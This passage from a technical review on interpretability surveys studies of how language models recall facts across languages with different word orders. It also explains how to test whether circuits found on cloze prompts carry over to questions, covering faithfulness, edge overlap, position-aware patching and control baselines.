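| Korean | SOV | 116 | 308 | 630 |
| Japanese | SOV | 6 | 42 | 358 |
| Persian | SOV | 7 | 31 | 406 |
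| Arabic | VSO | 811 | 1,790 | 488 |
| Hebrew | VSO | 13 | 107 | 565 |

They dropped Japanese, Persian and Hebrew for both decoder-only models, and Korean for XGLM. The templates aren't the only cause of the low counts. XGLM completed 6 of 1,790 Japanese prompts correctly, and neither decoder-only model had Persian or Hebrew among its intended training languages. This leaves Turkish and, for EuroLLM, Korean as the only verb-final languages with decoder-only evidence.

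The facts also differ between the groups. For most languages, Fierro and colleagues used only facts available in all of them. This left too few examples in the study's four SOV languages, Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Persian, so they lifted the restriction for them.

### What differs from English GPT models

Fierro and colleagues first used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and then restores one part of the model at a time. Restoring the MLP layers at the last subject token had a strong effect in EuroLLM and mT5, as in GPT-2 XL. XGLM showed no such effect, even in English. At the final token, both MLP and attention layers near the top of all three models helped restore the answer, whereas in GPT-2 XL mainly the attention layers did.

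Within each model, the maps looked much the same in every language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports the same for facts about cities in four larger models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama. This agreement is weaker evidence about word order than it seems, because the tracing adds noise to the subject and so can't detect anything at relation words that come before it.

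The attention knockout results differed more from the 2023 results. Blocking the final token's attention to the subject hurt recall most in the later layers of all three models, but blocking its attention to the other words hurt recall at every depth. The effect of blocking the other words was strongest in the early layers of XGLM, while in EuroLLM and mT5 it peaked once early and once late. Relation information therefore doesn't strictly reach the final token before subject information in these models, though it seemed to in GPT-2. However, the knockouts treated all the words outside the subject as one group, and Fierro and colleagues accept that this method can't isolate the relation's path.

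They also counted extraction events at the final token. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLP layers produced many of these. An MLP layer might only repeat an answer that attention had already extracted, so they counted how often an MLP layer extracted the answer when attention had not done so earlier. In most languages the MLP layers extracted the answer themselves, but in English attention did most of the extraction, as in GPT-2. In mT5, the answer mostly came from cross-attention, through which the decoder reads the encoder's states.

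The difference between English and the other languages appears within the same model, so architecture can't explain it. Clause order probably doesn't explain it either, since four of the seven non-English languages that remained for EuroLLM are SVO, like English. The late MLP layers may be converting the answer into the output language, a step that English prompts may not need.

### Moving the final token from English into another language

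To find out when the output language enters the computation, Fierro and colleagues patched the final token's state from an English prompt into a prompt in another language. The English prompt might be "France's capital is". They used two kinds of receiving prompt:

- **Same relation, different subject.** The receiving prompt is "La capital de Alemania es" (The capital of Germany is). If the model answers "Berlin", in English spelling, the patched state already specified English as the output language but not yet the answer. If it answers "París", in Spanish, the state held the answer before the language.
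- **Same subject, different relation.** The receiving prompt is "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (The official language of France is). If the model answers "París", the state held the relation "capital" but had not yet fixed the output language.

In the decoder-only models, the first kind of prompt often produced answers like "Berlin" and rarely "París" (at most 7% of pairs for any language in EuroLLM). The second kind often produced "París". The final token therefore receives the relation first and then the output language, before the model extracts the answer. By the middle stage, the final token's state works as a function vector that makes the model give, for example, the English name of the capital of whatever country the receiving prompt names.

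mT5 showed no such separation. Relation and language arrived at about the same layers, roughly 15 to 21 of 24. Fierro and colleagues suggest that its decoder has the encoder's finished states available at every layer, so it has no reason to collect information in stages.

They don't compare the languages by word order, but the appendix gives results for each language, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows how often the patch produced each telling answer:

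| Receiving language | Clause order | "París" type, EuroLLM | "París" type, XGLM | "Berlin" type, EuroLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | SVO | 42% | 18% | 34% |
| Vietnamese | SVO | 4% | 9% | 16% |
| Russian | SVO | 62% | 65% | 64% |
| Ukrainian | SVO | 66% | 17% | 63% |
| Turkish | SOV | 57% | 36% | 25% |
| Korean | SOV | 71% | 41% | 76% |
| Arabic | VSO | 53% | 40% | 66% |

The "París" columns come from prompts with the same subject, and the "Berlin" column from prompts with the same relation. Neither outcome follows clause order. The SVO languages span almost the whole range, and Korean has the highest rates in EuroLLM. Script fits the last column better, since the three languages written in the Latin alphabet have the lowest rates, but Japanese, at 12%, is an exception.

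A relation signal from an English prompt also works in Turkish and Korean, where the name of a country normally comes before a word like "capital". The signal at the final token apparently doesn't depend on one particular word order. The samples are small (102 Turkish and 98 Korean pairs in EuroLLM, fewer in XGLM). The patch also leaves the subject's state unchanged, so it can't show whether the relation changes that state when the relation comes before the subject.

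### Questions instead of unfinished sentences

*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) avoids the verb-final problem by using questions. Its dataset, KLAR, covers 17 languages with prompts such as "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:", so the attribute always comes last. The Chinese version of that question begins with "Canada", making it a subject-first question, which most English studies leave out.

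Wang and colleagues compared the final token's states across languages in Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and BLOOM (560 million). States for different facts began to diverge by relation at around layer 9, and by answer at layer 12 in Llama 2 and layer 15 in BLOOM. The answer took on the prompt's language later, at layer 28 in Llama 2 and layer 19 in BLOOM. In the middle layers, states for the same fact in English and another language had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

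In Wang and colleagues' study, the model seems to settle on the language after the answer, whereas Fierro and colleagues found that the language comes first. Both could be right, because Fierro and colleagues measured when the final token receives information about which language to use, while Wang and colleagues measured when the answer itself changes language. A model could select Spanish early and convert the answer late. The two studies also used different models and prompt formats, so comparing them can't show whether questions change the order of the steps. Wang and colleagues don't separate subject-first from relation-first questions either.

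### Where recall fails outside English

*Paths Not Taken* tested one decoder-only model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 477 facts in each of six languages. The published example prompts, one per relation and language, differ sharply in word order:

| Order, out of ten relations | Chinese, Japanese, Korean | English | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject first | 10 each | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Relation first | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
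| Relation words on both sides | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The earlier knockouts hurt most in the same layers (10 to 20 of 28) for English and for the other five languages combined. If word order greatly changed the layers where information moves, a set made up mostly of subject-first prompts should differ from English. But that set also includes French and Spanish, and each knockout covered six layers, so a shift of a few layers might not show up.

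The model answered only 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly. To see where the others failed, the researchers projected the final token's state onto the vocabulary at each layer. In successful cases, the English answer usually ranked first around layer 21, and the answer in the prompt's language overtook it in the last layers. Among the failures, 21.7% had the right English answer at layer 21 but did not convert it correctly into the prompt's language. The other 78.3% did not have the right English answer at that layer. In about a quarter of the correct cases, however, the correct English answer did not rank first at layer 21, so this English step is not always necessary.

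The earlier failure seems to begin with the relation. At layer 16, an English word for the relation ranked first at the final token in 43.3% of English prompts but in 32.7% of non-English prompts. Word order doesn't easily explain this gap. In the Japanese prompt for a country's language, the relation word comes right before the last particle, closer to the end than "language" is in "The official language in Canada is".

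Putting five worked examples before the query raised the non-English rates close to the English ones, even though the query's word order stayed the same. Word order could still be the obstacle, because the examples in such tests usually show the query's relation in advance, which makes a subject-first query work partly like a relation-first one.

For each relation, the researchers switched off the five attention heads that mattered most for English prompts. Accuracy dropped clearly on non-English prompts that the model had answered correctly, and changed little on those it had failed. This suggests that the model uses some of the same heads for English and other languages when it recalls a fact correctly. However, the researchers published a breakdown by language only for the failed prompts, so French and Spanish, whose word orders resemble that of English, could account for much of the drop.

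Some of the failures may come from the prompts rather than from recall. The example prompt for classifying animals is "Elephant is biologically classified as a" in English, but the Japanese and Korean versions end in the verb and read as complete sentences, "Elephants are biologically classified." The answer belongs before that verb, so a model is unlikely to add "mammal" after it.

### Separating order from everything else

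A difference between Japanese and English could come from word order, the script, the tokenizer, the amount of training text or the quality of the translated prompts. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026) compared 68 models, each trained on a single language. When each model was trained on 5 megabytes of text, SVO and SOV languages scored almost identically. With more data, SVO languages scored higher, but this advantage was associated with the amount and quality of text available in each language rather than with word order itself.

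Recall also depends on whether the model recognises the subject's name. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models rarely gave consistent answers across languages when they failed to match a name in one language to its version in the other. Adding the English name to the query substantially improved both accuracy and consistency. A model that doesn't recognise a name in Korean script will fail wherever the name appears in the sentence.

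Comparisons within one language would avoid most of these problems, because the training data, script and names stay the same. Languages with flexible word order could also supply the natural pairs that the experiment on years lacked in English. A model like mT5 would be a useful control, since its encoder has no causal mask. If word order had an effect in EuroLLM but not in mT5, that would suggest the mask is the cause, although the two models also differ in other ways.

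## How to test whether a circuit carries over to another format

Suppose a researcher has found the attention heads and MLP layers that produce "Paris" after "The capital of France is". To test whether the same parts answer "Q: What is the capital of France? A:", the researcher can disable everything else and measure how well the model still answers the question. Researchers have run such tests on arithmetic, facts and prompts about names. The test is simple to run, but its score can mislead in several ways.

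### How researchers find a circuit

Circuit discovery treats a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, MLP layers, the input embeddings and the output logits. An edge joins two nodes when the second reads something the first added to the residual stream. A circuit is a set of these edges, and the aim is to keep as few as possible while preserving the behaviour.

Researchers score an edge by activation patching. They run one prompt, such as "The capital of France is", with edge $e$ carrying its value from another, such as "The capital of Japan is". The score is the resulting change in a metric $M$, usually the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one (here "Paris" minus "Tokyo"):

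$$g(e) = M(x \mid e \leftarrow e') - M(x)$$

This takes one run per edge, and large models have too many edges. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of how models grade text, counted about 1.46 million candidate edges for one task in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. Gradients give a much cheaper estimate. If the edge runs from component $u$ to component $v$,

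$$g(e) \approx (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v M(x)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts, and the gradient measures how the metric responds to small changes in what $v$ reads. The researcher can then estimate every edge's score from a few runs, though the estimate is less reliable when the two outputs differ a lot.

Keeping only the highest-scoring edges can leave fragments that don't connect the input to the output, so some methods build the circuit outwards step by step. Another method, ACDC, starts from the whole graph and removes an edge if doing so barely changes the model's predictions. When Feldhus and colleagues ran ACDC and a gradient method on the same ten pairs of prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting 200-edge circuits shared only about 3% of their combined edges. A comparison of formats therefore needs to use the same method for each format.

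The test also needs the same kind of contrast in both formats, because patching finds only the parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, warn that a circuit depends on the contrast and the template that produced it. Their alternative, which needs no second prompt, averages gradients over paraphrases of a prompt and keeps the directions that recur. On twelve tasks in two small models, it did about as well as gradient-based patching or better. This method suits a search for what formats share, but it would be a poor way to measure how they differ, because the averaging treats differences between paraphrases as noise.

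### Faithfulness, with a worked example

Faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model and with a model in which the researcher has ablated (disabled) every edge, usually by feeding in values from the contrasting prompt:

$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{ablated})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{ablated})}$$

Here $m$ is the average of the metric over the test prompts. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than no circuit. When the circuit comes from one format and all three values of $m$ are measured on another, $F$ is the cross-format faithfulness.

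The figures in this table are invented:

| Circuit found on | Tested on | Circuit | Full model | All ablated | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation-first cloze | Relation-first cloze | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Relation-first cloze | Questions | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Questions | Questions | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.88 |

In the second row, the circuit scores 0.5 higher than the ablated model, out of a possible 2.5, which gives 0.20. Without subtracting the ablated score, the result would be 1.0 out of 3.0, or 0.33. Part of that 0.33 comes from a slight preference for the right answer that remains when every edge is ablated. Some studies report the plain ratio, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

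The third row shows that a small circuit can answer questions, so the relation-first circuit in the second row fails because it has the wrong edges. If the circuit found on questions had also reached only 0.20, the more likely explanation would be that the method doesn't work on questions or that the model spreads the task over too many parts.

Even with the third row, a faithfulness of 0.20 isn't enough to conclude that the model recalls the fact differently. The relation-first circuit wouldn't be expected to include edges that carry information through "?" and "A:", and it might lack only those. The researcher could add just the question circuit's edges at these last tokens and measure again. If faithfulness rose to nearly 0.88, the two formats would share the recall step and differ in how the answer reaches the end of the prompt.

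Transfer from questions to cloze prompts also needs testing, because transfer can work better in one direction than the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits for copying rare words with circuits for copying common words. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the rare-word circuits got 92.1% of common-word prompts right, but the common-word circuits got only 71.7% of rare-word prompts right. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the common-word circuits' edges, so comparisons between formats should also use circuits of matching size.

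How the researcher disables the rest of the model matters even more. The strict method, edge-level evaluation, keeps only the selected edges. A looser method keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the looser method raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In a comparison of formats, the looser method could let a cloze circuit use question-specific edges outside the circuit, which would make transfer look better than it is.

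Averaging can also distort the score. Feldhus and colleagues first summed the gains over all prompts and divided by the summed gaps, as in the invented example. In one case, the top five edges seemed to recover 110% of the full model's score because a few prompts with large gaps dominated. The researchers switched to reporting the median ratio across pairs of prompts, leaving out pairs with a gap close to zero.

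### Three tests that can disagree

Three common ways to compare circuits are cross-format faithfulness, edge overlap, and checking whether the circuit gets the same individual prompts right as the full model. Edge overlap takes the least compute. It is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 200 edges each and share 120, the overlap is 120 out of 280, or about 43%.

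Low overlap between circuits doesn't imply different computations. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for one copying task. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. Only the words' frequency in the training data varied. Average overlap between circuits from different frequency groups ranged from 37% to 76% across the models, and overlap within a group was 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points higher. This gap was statistically reliable in every model, so it looked as if the models handled rare and common words differently.

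In the transfer tests, however, edges found for one frequency group also improved accuracy on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges unique to one group and added them to the edges common to all groups. The accuracy gain on other groups was 97% of the gain on the original group in the largest model and 81% in the smallest. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement found the same pattern. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a model can have many interchangeable routes for one computation, and that the discovery method keeps some and drops others almost by chance.

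Shared components don't guarantee that a circuit carries over to another format. Feldhus and colleagues asked models to judge the same text in two output formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a label such as "Yes" or "No". The rating and label circuits shared some components in all five models. The researchers recorded those components' activations while the model gave a high rating, then inserted them into a label prompt that the model would otherwise answer negatively. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, this flipped the label in 99.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, but in only 4.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7% in Gemma-3-12B.

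Feldhus and colleagues think the models form a judgement in a shared middle stage and then convert it into a rating or label in format-specific late layers, which sometimes can't use the transplanted activations. They acknowledge that the shared components may instead hold the judgement in a different form for each format. Judging a text is a different task from recalling a fact, but the same doubt applies to a cloze circuit and a question circuit that use the same heads, since those heads may carry different signals in each format.

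A circuit can have high average faithfulness and still give different answers from the full model on individual prompts. For example, it might preserve the model's strong preference for "Paris" on an easy question but lose its weak preferences on obscure ones. The average would barely change, but the answers to the obscure questions would. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports "hard faithfulness", how often the circuit's most likely next token matches the full model's.

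A test of whether a cloze circuit carries over to another format should measure whether the circuit gets the same questions right as the full model. If each answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, they would agree on about 68 by chance, with both right on about 64 and both wrong on about 4. The test also needs questions that the full model gets wrong. Many recall studies keep only the questions the model answers correctly, which leaves no variation in the model's results to compare with the circuit's.

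### Matching positions across formats

Formats differ in length, so the same token position can hold different parts of the prompt. For example, the second-to-last token is "France" in "The capital of France is" but "A" in "Q: What is the capital of France? A:". Feldhus and colleagues counted token positions from the end so that the answer slot lined up across prompts. This works for prompts that share a template, but not for comparing a cloze prompt with a question.

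Many automated methods avoid the problem by ignoring positions. They add up each edge's scores over all tokens and keep or drop it everywhere at once. Haklay and colleagues identify two errors that this causes:

- **Cancellation.** An edge that scores +100 at one token and −100 at another has a total of zero and drops out, although it matters a great deal at both.
- **Overestimation.** An edge with a small effect at many tokens can outrank one with a large effect at a single token.

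One study ranked the edges in GPT-2 small with and without each of two errors, cancellation and overestimation, using sentences about who gave something to whom. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, and overestimation changed 17.5%. Using different samples of the data changed only about 4%.

Ignoring token positions is a particular problem for factual recall, because it hides whether the model extracts the answer at the subject or at the final token. If an MLP layer and a later head do the extraction, a circuit without positions has the same edge between them in both cases. Two formats could then have identical circuits even though the model extracts "Paris" at different tokens.

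Haklay and colleagues' method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives each component a separate node at every token and scores edges that carry information from one token to another. To score what the head at "is" reads from "France", for example, PEAP computes how the head's output would change if only that reading came from the contrasting prompt, then multiplies the change by the gradient, as before.

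PEAP combines prompts of different lengths by dividing each into labelled spans. Haklay and colleagues call the list of labels a schema. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject span is "war", while in another prompt it could be "Black Plague", which has more tokens. The score of an edge between two spans is the sum of the scores of the token-level edges between them, averaged over prompts. To test the circuit on a prompt, the researcher converts each span-level edge back into the token-level edges it covers. On a task about completing years, PEAP's circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than circuits that ignore token position and were equally faithful.

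A relation-first cloze prompt and the matching question can use one schema, for example:

| Span | Cloze prompt | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "The" | "Q: What is the" |
| Relation | "capital of" | "capital of" |
| Subject | "France" | "France" |
| Ending | "is" | "? A:" |

The choice of spans affects the result. In the task about years, the schemas that gave the most faithful small circuits split the first year into two spans of two digits each, while a weaker schema treated all four digits as one span. For factual recall, the last subject token should probably have its own span, because it has a special role in the three-step account.

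Subject-first prompts don't fit this schema. Haklay and colleagues require every prompt to have the same spans in the same order, because the order determines which edges can exist. A relation-first prompt can have an edge from "capital" to "France", but the causal mask rules out that edge in "France's capital is", where "France" comes first. Their own data had the same problem, since some sentences named the recipient first and others the giver, so they treated these as two datasets. They note that a schema could put both names in one span, but this would mix the signals from the two positions. For facts, merging the subject and relation would remove the difference in word order that the researcher wants to study.

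A partial solution is to compare only the edges that exist in both orders, such as those from the subject and the relation to the final token. This would show whether the last step is the same, but it would miss any early combination of relation and subject at "France", which is possible only in a relation-first prompt.

### What counts as a high overlap

An overlap of 75% could mean that two circuits are practically the same or that a quarter of the mechanism has changed. To interpret it, a researcher needs a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling is the overlap between circuits found on two halves of the same data with the same wording, where any difference is sampling noise. The floor is the overlap between random sets of edges.

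Feldhus and colleagues used a ceiling and a floor for circuit overlap to check whether rewording their grading instructions changed the circuit. In Qwen2.5-7B, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the original and reworded prompts gave 200-edge circuits that overlapped by 74.9%. They put the ceiling, which is the overlap between circuits from different samples, at 65% to 70% and the floor below 5%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than drawing a new sample would have.

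The overlap is above the ceiling, so the ceiling isn't a strict limit. Each half of the data contains fewer prompts, which makes the circuits noisier, and the halves contain different texts. The original and reworded prompts probably contained the same texts, so their circuits may share quirks of those texts. A fairer test would use the same number of facts for each circuit and different facts for the two circuits being compared, both when measuring the ceiling and when comparing formats.

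A second set of rewordings also changed the labels in the prompt, such as "Premise" to "Statement A". This reduced the overlap in the same model and task to 52.4%, which is far above the random floor but close to the 24% to 49% that Feldhus and colleagues found between circuits for different grading tasks. Two circuits could overlap more than the random floor just because both have to read English and predict a word. A comparison of cloze prompts and questions would therefore benefit from a second baseline, such as the overlap between circuits for capitals and circuits for an unrelated kind of fact in the same format.

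The ceiling on overlap also varies a lot between models. For rating the sentiment of reviews, 100-edge circuits found on two halves of the data overlapped by 77.5% in Qwen2.5-14B but by only 22.4% in Gemma-3-12B, with equal amounts of data. A cross-format overlap of 25% would therefore be a large drop in Qwen2.5-14B but no drop in Gemma-3-12B.

Cross-format faithfulness should also be compared with a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling is the faithfulness of the test format's own circuit, 0.88 in the invented example, and the floor is the score of random circuits of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each circuit they found with 100 random ones, and it always scored higher than all of them.

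### Checking that the test can find a difference

If a cloze circuit transfers well to questions, either the model uses the same mechanism for both formats or the test is not sensitive enough to detect the difference. These explanations can be separated with a positive control, in which the same procedure is run on a case where the mechanisms are known to differ.

In their main result, Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable difference in function between rare and common words, so they tested whether their circuit pipeline could detect a known difference. They trained small transformers on an artificial task with two cues. One cue meant the model should find an earlier occurrence of the query in the prompt and copy the token that followed it. The other meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Before searching for circuits, they disabled groups of components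 directly and confirmed that the two rules depended on different groups in six trained models. The pipeline then found differences in both edges and function in these models, so they attribute their main result to the copying task and not to an insensitive method.

They also estimated that the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for prompts from a circuit's own frequency group. The test could easily have missed a smaller advantage.

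The control shows that the pipeline can distinguish copying from the prompt from answering from memory. These are very different operations, so the pipeline might still miss a subtler difference between formats. The circuits also ignored token positions, so the control can't show that the method would notice a fact being extracted at the subject in one format and at the final token in the other.

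A closer control would train a small model to use different mechanisms for statements and questions. For example, the training data could make the model narrow the subject's state to the requested attribute in one format and select the attribute at the final token in the other. After using direct interventions to confirm that the mechanisms differ, the researcher would check whether the pipeline detects the difference. If it did not, good transfer in a real model would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

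### Matching how the model reaches the answer

A model can give the right answer without recalling the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024, revised 2025) gives the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model may complete with "Sweden" because it recalls her birthplace or because the name sounds Swedish. The paper introduces PrISM, a method for building separate sets of prompts for exact recall, rules of thumb such as the name cue, guesswork and ordinary language modelling. The sets are specific to each model, since one model may recall a fact that another guesses.

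Causal tracing and an analysis of information flow confirmed that the middle MLP layers were important for exact recall and ordinary language modelling, but for guesses and rules of thumb, the late MLP layers at the final token were critical.

Guessing can produce a false difference between formats. A model might recall a birthplace when it completes a statement but guess from the sound of the name when it answers a question. Its cloze circuit would then rely on the middle MLP layers and its question circuit on the late ones, even if genuine recall worked the same way in both formats. Keeping only correct answers wouldn't remove the problem, because the answers would be identical. An average over many facts could also show a moderate shift between formats when the model has switched from recall to guessing on a minority of facts and the rest have not shifted.

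To avoid this problem, researchers can sort each fact separately in each format and compare circuits only for facts that the model recalls exactly in both. A simple extra check for the Lindgren case would replace the name with an invented Swedish-sounding one. If the model still outputs "Sweden" with similar confidence in one format, it may not be using knowledge of the author in that format.

Matching discards every fact that the model recalls in one format and guesses in the other. Format may affect these facts the most, so they deserve a separate analysis. If the model uses different circuits for them in the two formats, that would be a real effect of format, but it would reflect the difference between recalling and guessing. It wouldn't show whether recall itself uses a different circuit in each format.

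## What tests of circuit transfer have found

Few researchers have traced a circuit on one kind of prompt and then measured it on another. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, an early attempt to trace whole circuits for facts, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the small models GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters).

### Circuits for facts

They built a separate circuit for each of 14 kinds of knowledge, such as a country's capital or its language. They used ACDC, testing each edge by setting its signal to zero and checking the log probability of the right answer. The finished circuits in GPT-2 medium had between 92 and 573 edges.

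These circuits contain MLP layers and attention heads that read mainly the subject, mainly the relation, or both. For "The official language of France is", one head in layer 14 attends to the relation words and outputs words like "language". Another head in the same layer attends to "France" and already outputs "French". Both feed into the layer 17 MLP, after which "French" ranks first at the final token. The head that attends to "France" depends heavily on a relation head in layer 7. Yao and colleagues suspect that this earlier head activates it, but did not confirm this. If so, the relation helps choose what the model extracts from the subject, whereas in the additive account of recall that choice happens mostly in the final sum.

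To test each circuit, they ran it alone on held-out examples of the same kind of knowledge. Their measure was the share of prompts for which the right answer was among the ten likeliest words:

| Knowledge | Edges | Full model, discovery examples | Circuit, discovery examples | Full model, held-out examples | Circuit, held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
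| Landmark's country | 278 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country's language | 329 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Person's native language | 92 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Average of all 14 | | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Random circuits of the same size scored zero on the held-out examples. Yao and colleagues suggest that a circuit can beat the full model because noise from other components holds the model back. Another possibility is that the circuit ignores the country and raises the probability of the most common languages. Such a circuit would often have the right language among its top ten, while a random circuit would not. This strategy would be much less likely to work for capitals, but the capital result is uninformative because the full model also scored zero on the held-out examples.

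The circuits the paper illustrates come mostly from fill-in-the-blank prompts that name the relation before the subject, such as "The official currency of Malaysia is called". The main experiments change the facts but keep the kind of prompt, so they don't test whether a circuit found with one format is still faithful to the model's behavior in another.

Yao and colleagues came close to testing transfer when they looked at cases in which the model failed on a bare prompt but succeeded once the prompt included a worked example. The circuit for the longer prompt had several new heads, which attended mainly to the example. Switching these heads off lowered the score for comparatives ("small", "smaller") from 62.2 to 32.6, while switching off random heads lowered it to 58.2. For people's occupations, the score fell from 35.2 to 23.3, compared with 31.6 when random heads were switched off. The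 model therefore uses components when given an example that it doesn't use on the bare prompt. But the comparison mixes a change of prompt with a change from wrong to right answers, and it doesn't measure how well the bare prompt's circuit would perform on the longer prompt.

### When a question follows a false statement

A second line of work on facts compares statements and questions directly, though for a slightly different problem. The prompt first contradicts a fact the model has stored, and the model then either recalls the stored answer or copies the false one. In 2024, Ortu and colleagues found that a few attention heads largely determined which answer the model gave. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B and added Llama 3.1 8B.

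The original prompts make a false statement and then repeat it up to the answer, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The new prompts replace the repetition with a question, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". Dotsinski and colleagues kept only facts that the model got right without the false statement, and only prompts that it completed with either the true answer or the false one.

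They also intervened on two heads in GPT-2 small, multiplying by five the attention that the final token pays to the false answer. They call this an ablation, although it strengthens the heads. The heads work by pushing down the score of the false answer. In the table, the "neither" column comes from subtracting the two published counts from the number of prompts:

| Prompt given to GPT-2 small | Stored answer | False answer | Neither | Stored answer's share of all prompts |
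|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 304 | 5,794 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Repeated statement, heads strengthened | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 | 44.6% |
| Question | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 | 49.8% |
| Question, heads strengthened | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 | 63.5% |

Asking a question raised the stored answer's share about as much as strengthening the heads did. Replacing the opening word "Redefine" with "Review" or "Assess" had a far smaller effect, and the share stayed between 1.9% and 6.4%.

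For the condition in the last row, Dotsinski and colleagues report that 94% of predictions were factual, but this figure leaves out the prompts that yielded neither answer, about a third of the total. Strengthening the heads removed 1,996 false answers and added only 593 correct ones. The heads found on statements still suppressed copying on questions, but for most of the affected prompts the model produced a third word instead of the correct answer.

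In Pythia 6.9B, the stored answer's average score was lower than the false answer's with repeated statements but higher with questions. Llama 3.1 8B changed least, and the method also explained least about it. Its first 15 layers showed practically no effect on either answer, and about half of each answer's final score appeared in the last layer. On repeated statements, strengthening the two heads that most favoured the stored answer, or disabling the one that most favoured the false answer, raised the stored answer's share only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues can't tell whether Llama spreads the work over more heads or whether projecting its states onto the vocabulary misses the heads that matter.

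The comparison also cannot isolate question format, because the question moves the relation ahead of the subject as well. The repeated statement lets the model copy the false answer by continuing a phrase it has just read, and Dotsinski and colleagues favour this explanation. A third prompt, such as "The company that developed iPhone is", would have kept the statement format without the repetition.

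They also found that the subject's importance in the original GPT-2 results was partly an artefact of the data. More than half of the prompts asked who makes a vehicle or electronic product, and the product's name usually began with the maker's, as in "Honda Aviator". A model can find "Honda" in the subject without recalling anything. In prompts about the arts, where the name doesn't include the answer, the subject's position contributed little, and strengthening the two heads usually left the false answer ahead of the true one. The heads therefore transferred better to a new format than to a new topic.

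Sensitivity to phrasing also appears in newer models. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on similar conflicts and found that the phrasing of the question alone could change the probability of the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. The preference for one answer or the other became readable from the models' internal states mainly in the late layers. Both findings are consistent with formats sharing much of the early processing and differing in how the model settles on an answer at the end, but they don't establish this, because the paper compared outputs and readable states without transferring any circuit.

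### Arithmetic in digits and in words

The most direct test of whether a circuit predicts behaviour on another format used arithmetic. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 sums in four formats: digits ("44 + 22 ="), English words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), Spanish words and Italian words. Every prompt began with one worked example in the same format.

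To find a circuit, they compared each sum with a version in which plus and minus were swapped. They scored each MLP unit (a single number inside an MLP layer) at the last position of the prompt, using the same kind of gradient estimate that other researchers use for edges. The metric measures how much the model prefers its answer to the original sum over its answer to the swapped one, rescaled to run from 0 on the swapped prompt to 1 on the original. They used the model's own answers even when these were wrong, because in a format the model mostly fails, scoring against the correct answers would find the units that could have produced those answers instead of the units the model used.

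De Varda and colleagues defined the digit circuit as the 1% of units with the highest average scores on digit sums. They then took two measurements on each verbal format. The first is overlap with the digit circuit, counted in units instead of edges. The second, loading, is the sum of a single problem's scores over the units in the digit circuit.

At the level of formats, overlap fell in the same order as accuracy:

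| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is well above chance. But at an overlap of 0.145, the digit and English circuits share only about a quarter of their units. The ordering held in every model, but it is weak evidence by itself because it covers only three verbal formats. The models were presumably also trained on different amounts of English, Spanish and Italian text, which could affect both columns.

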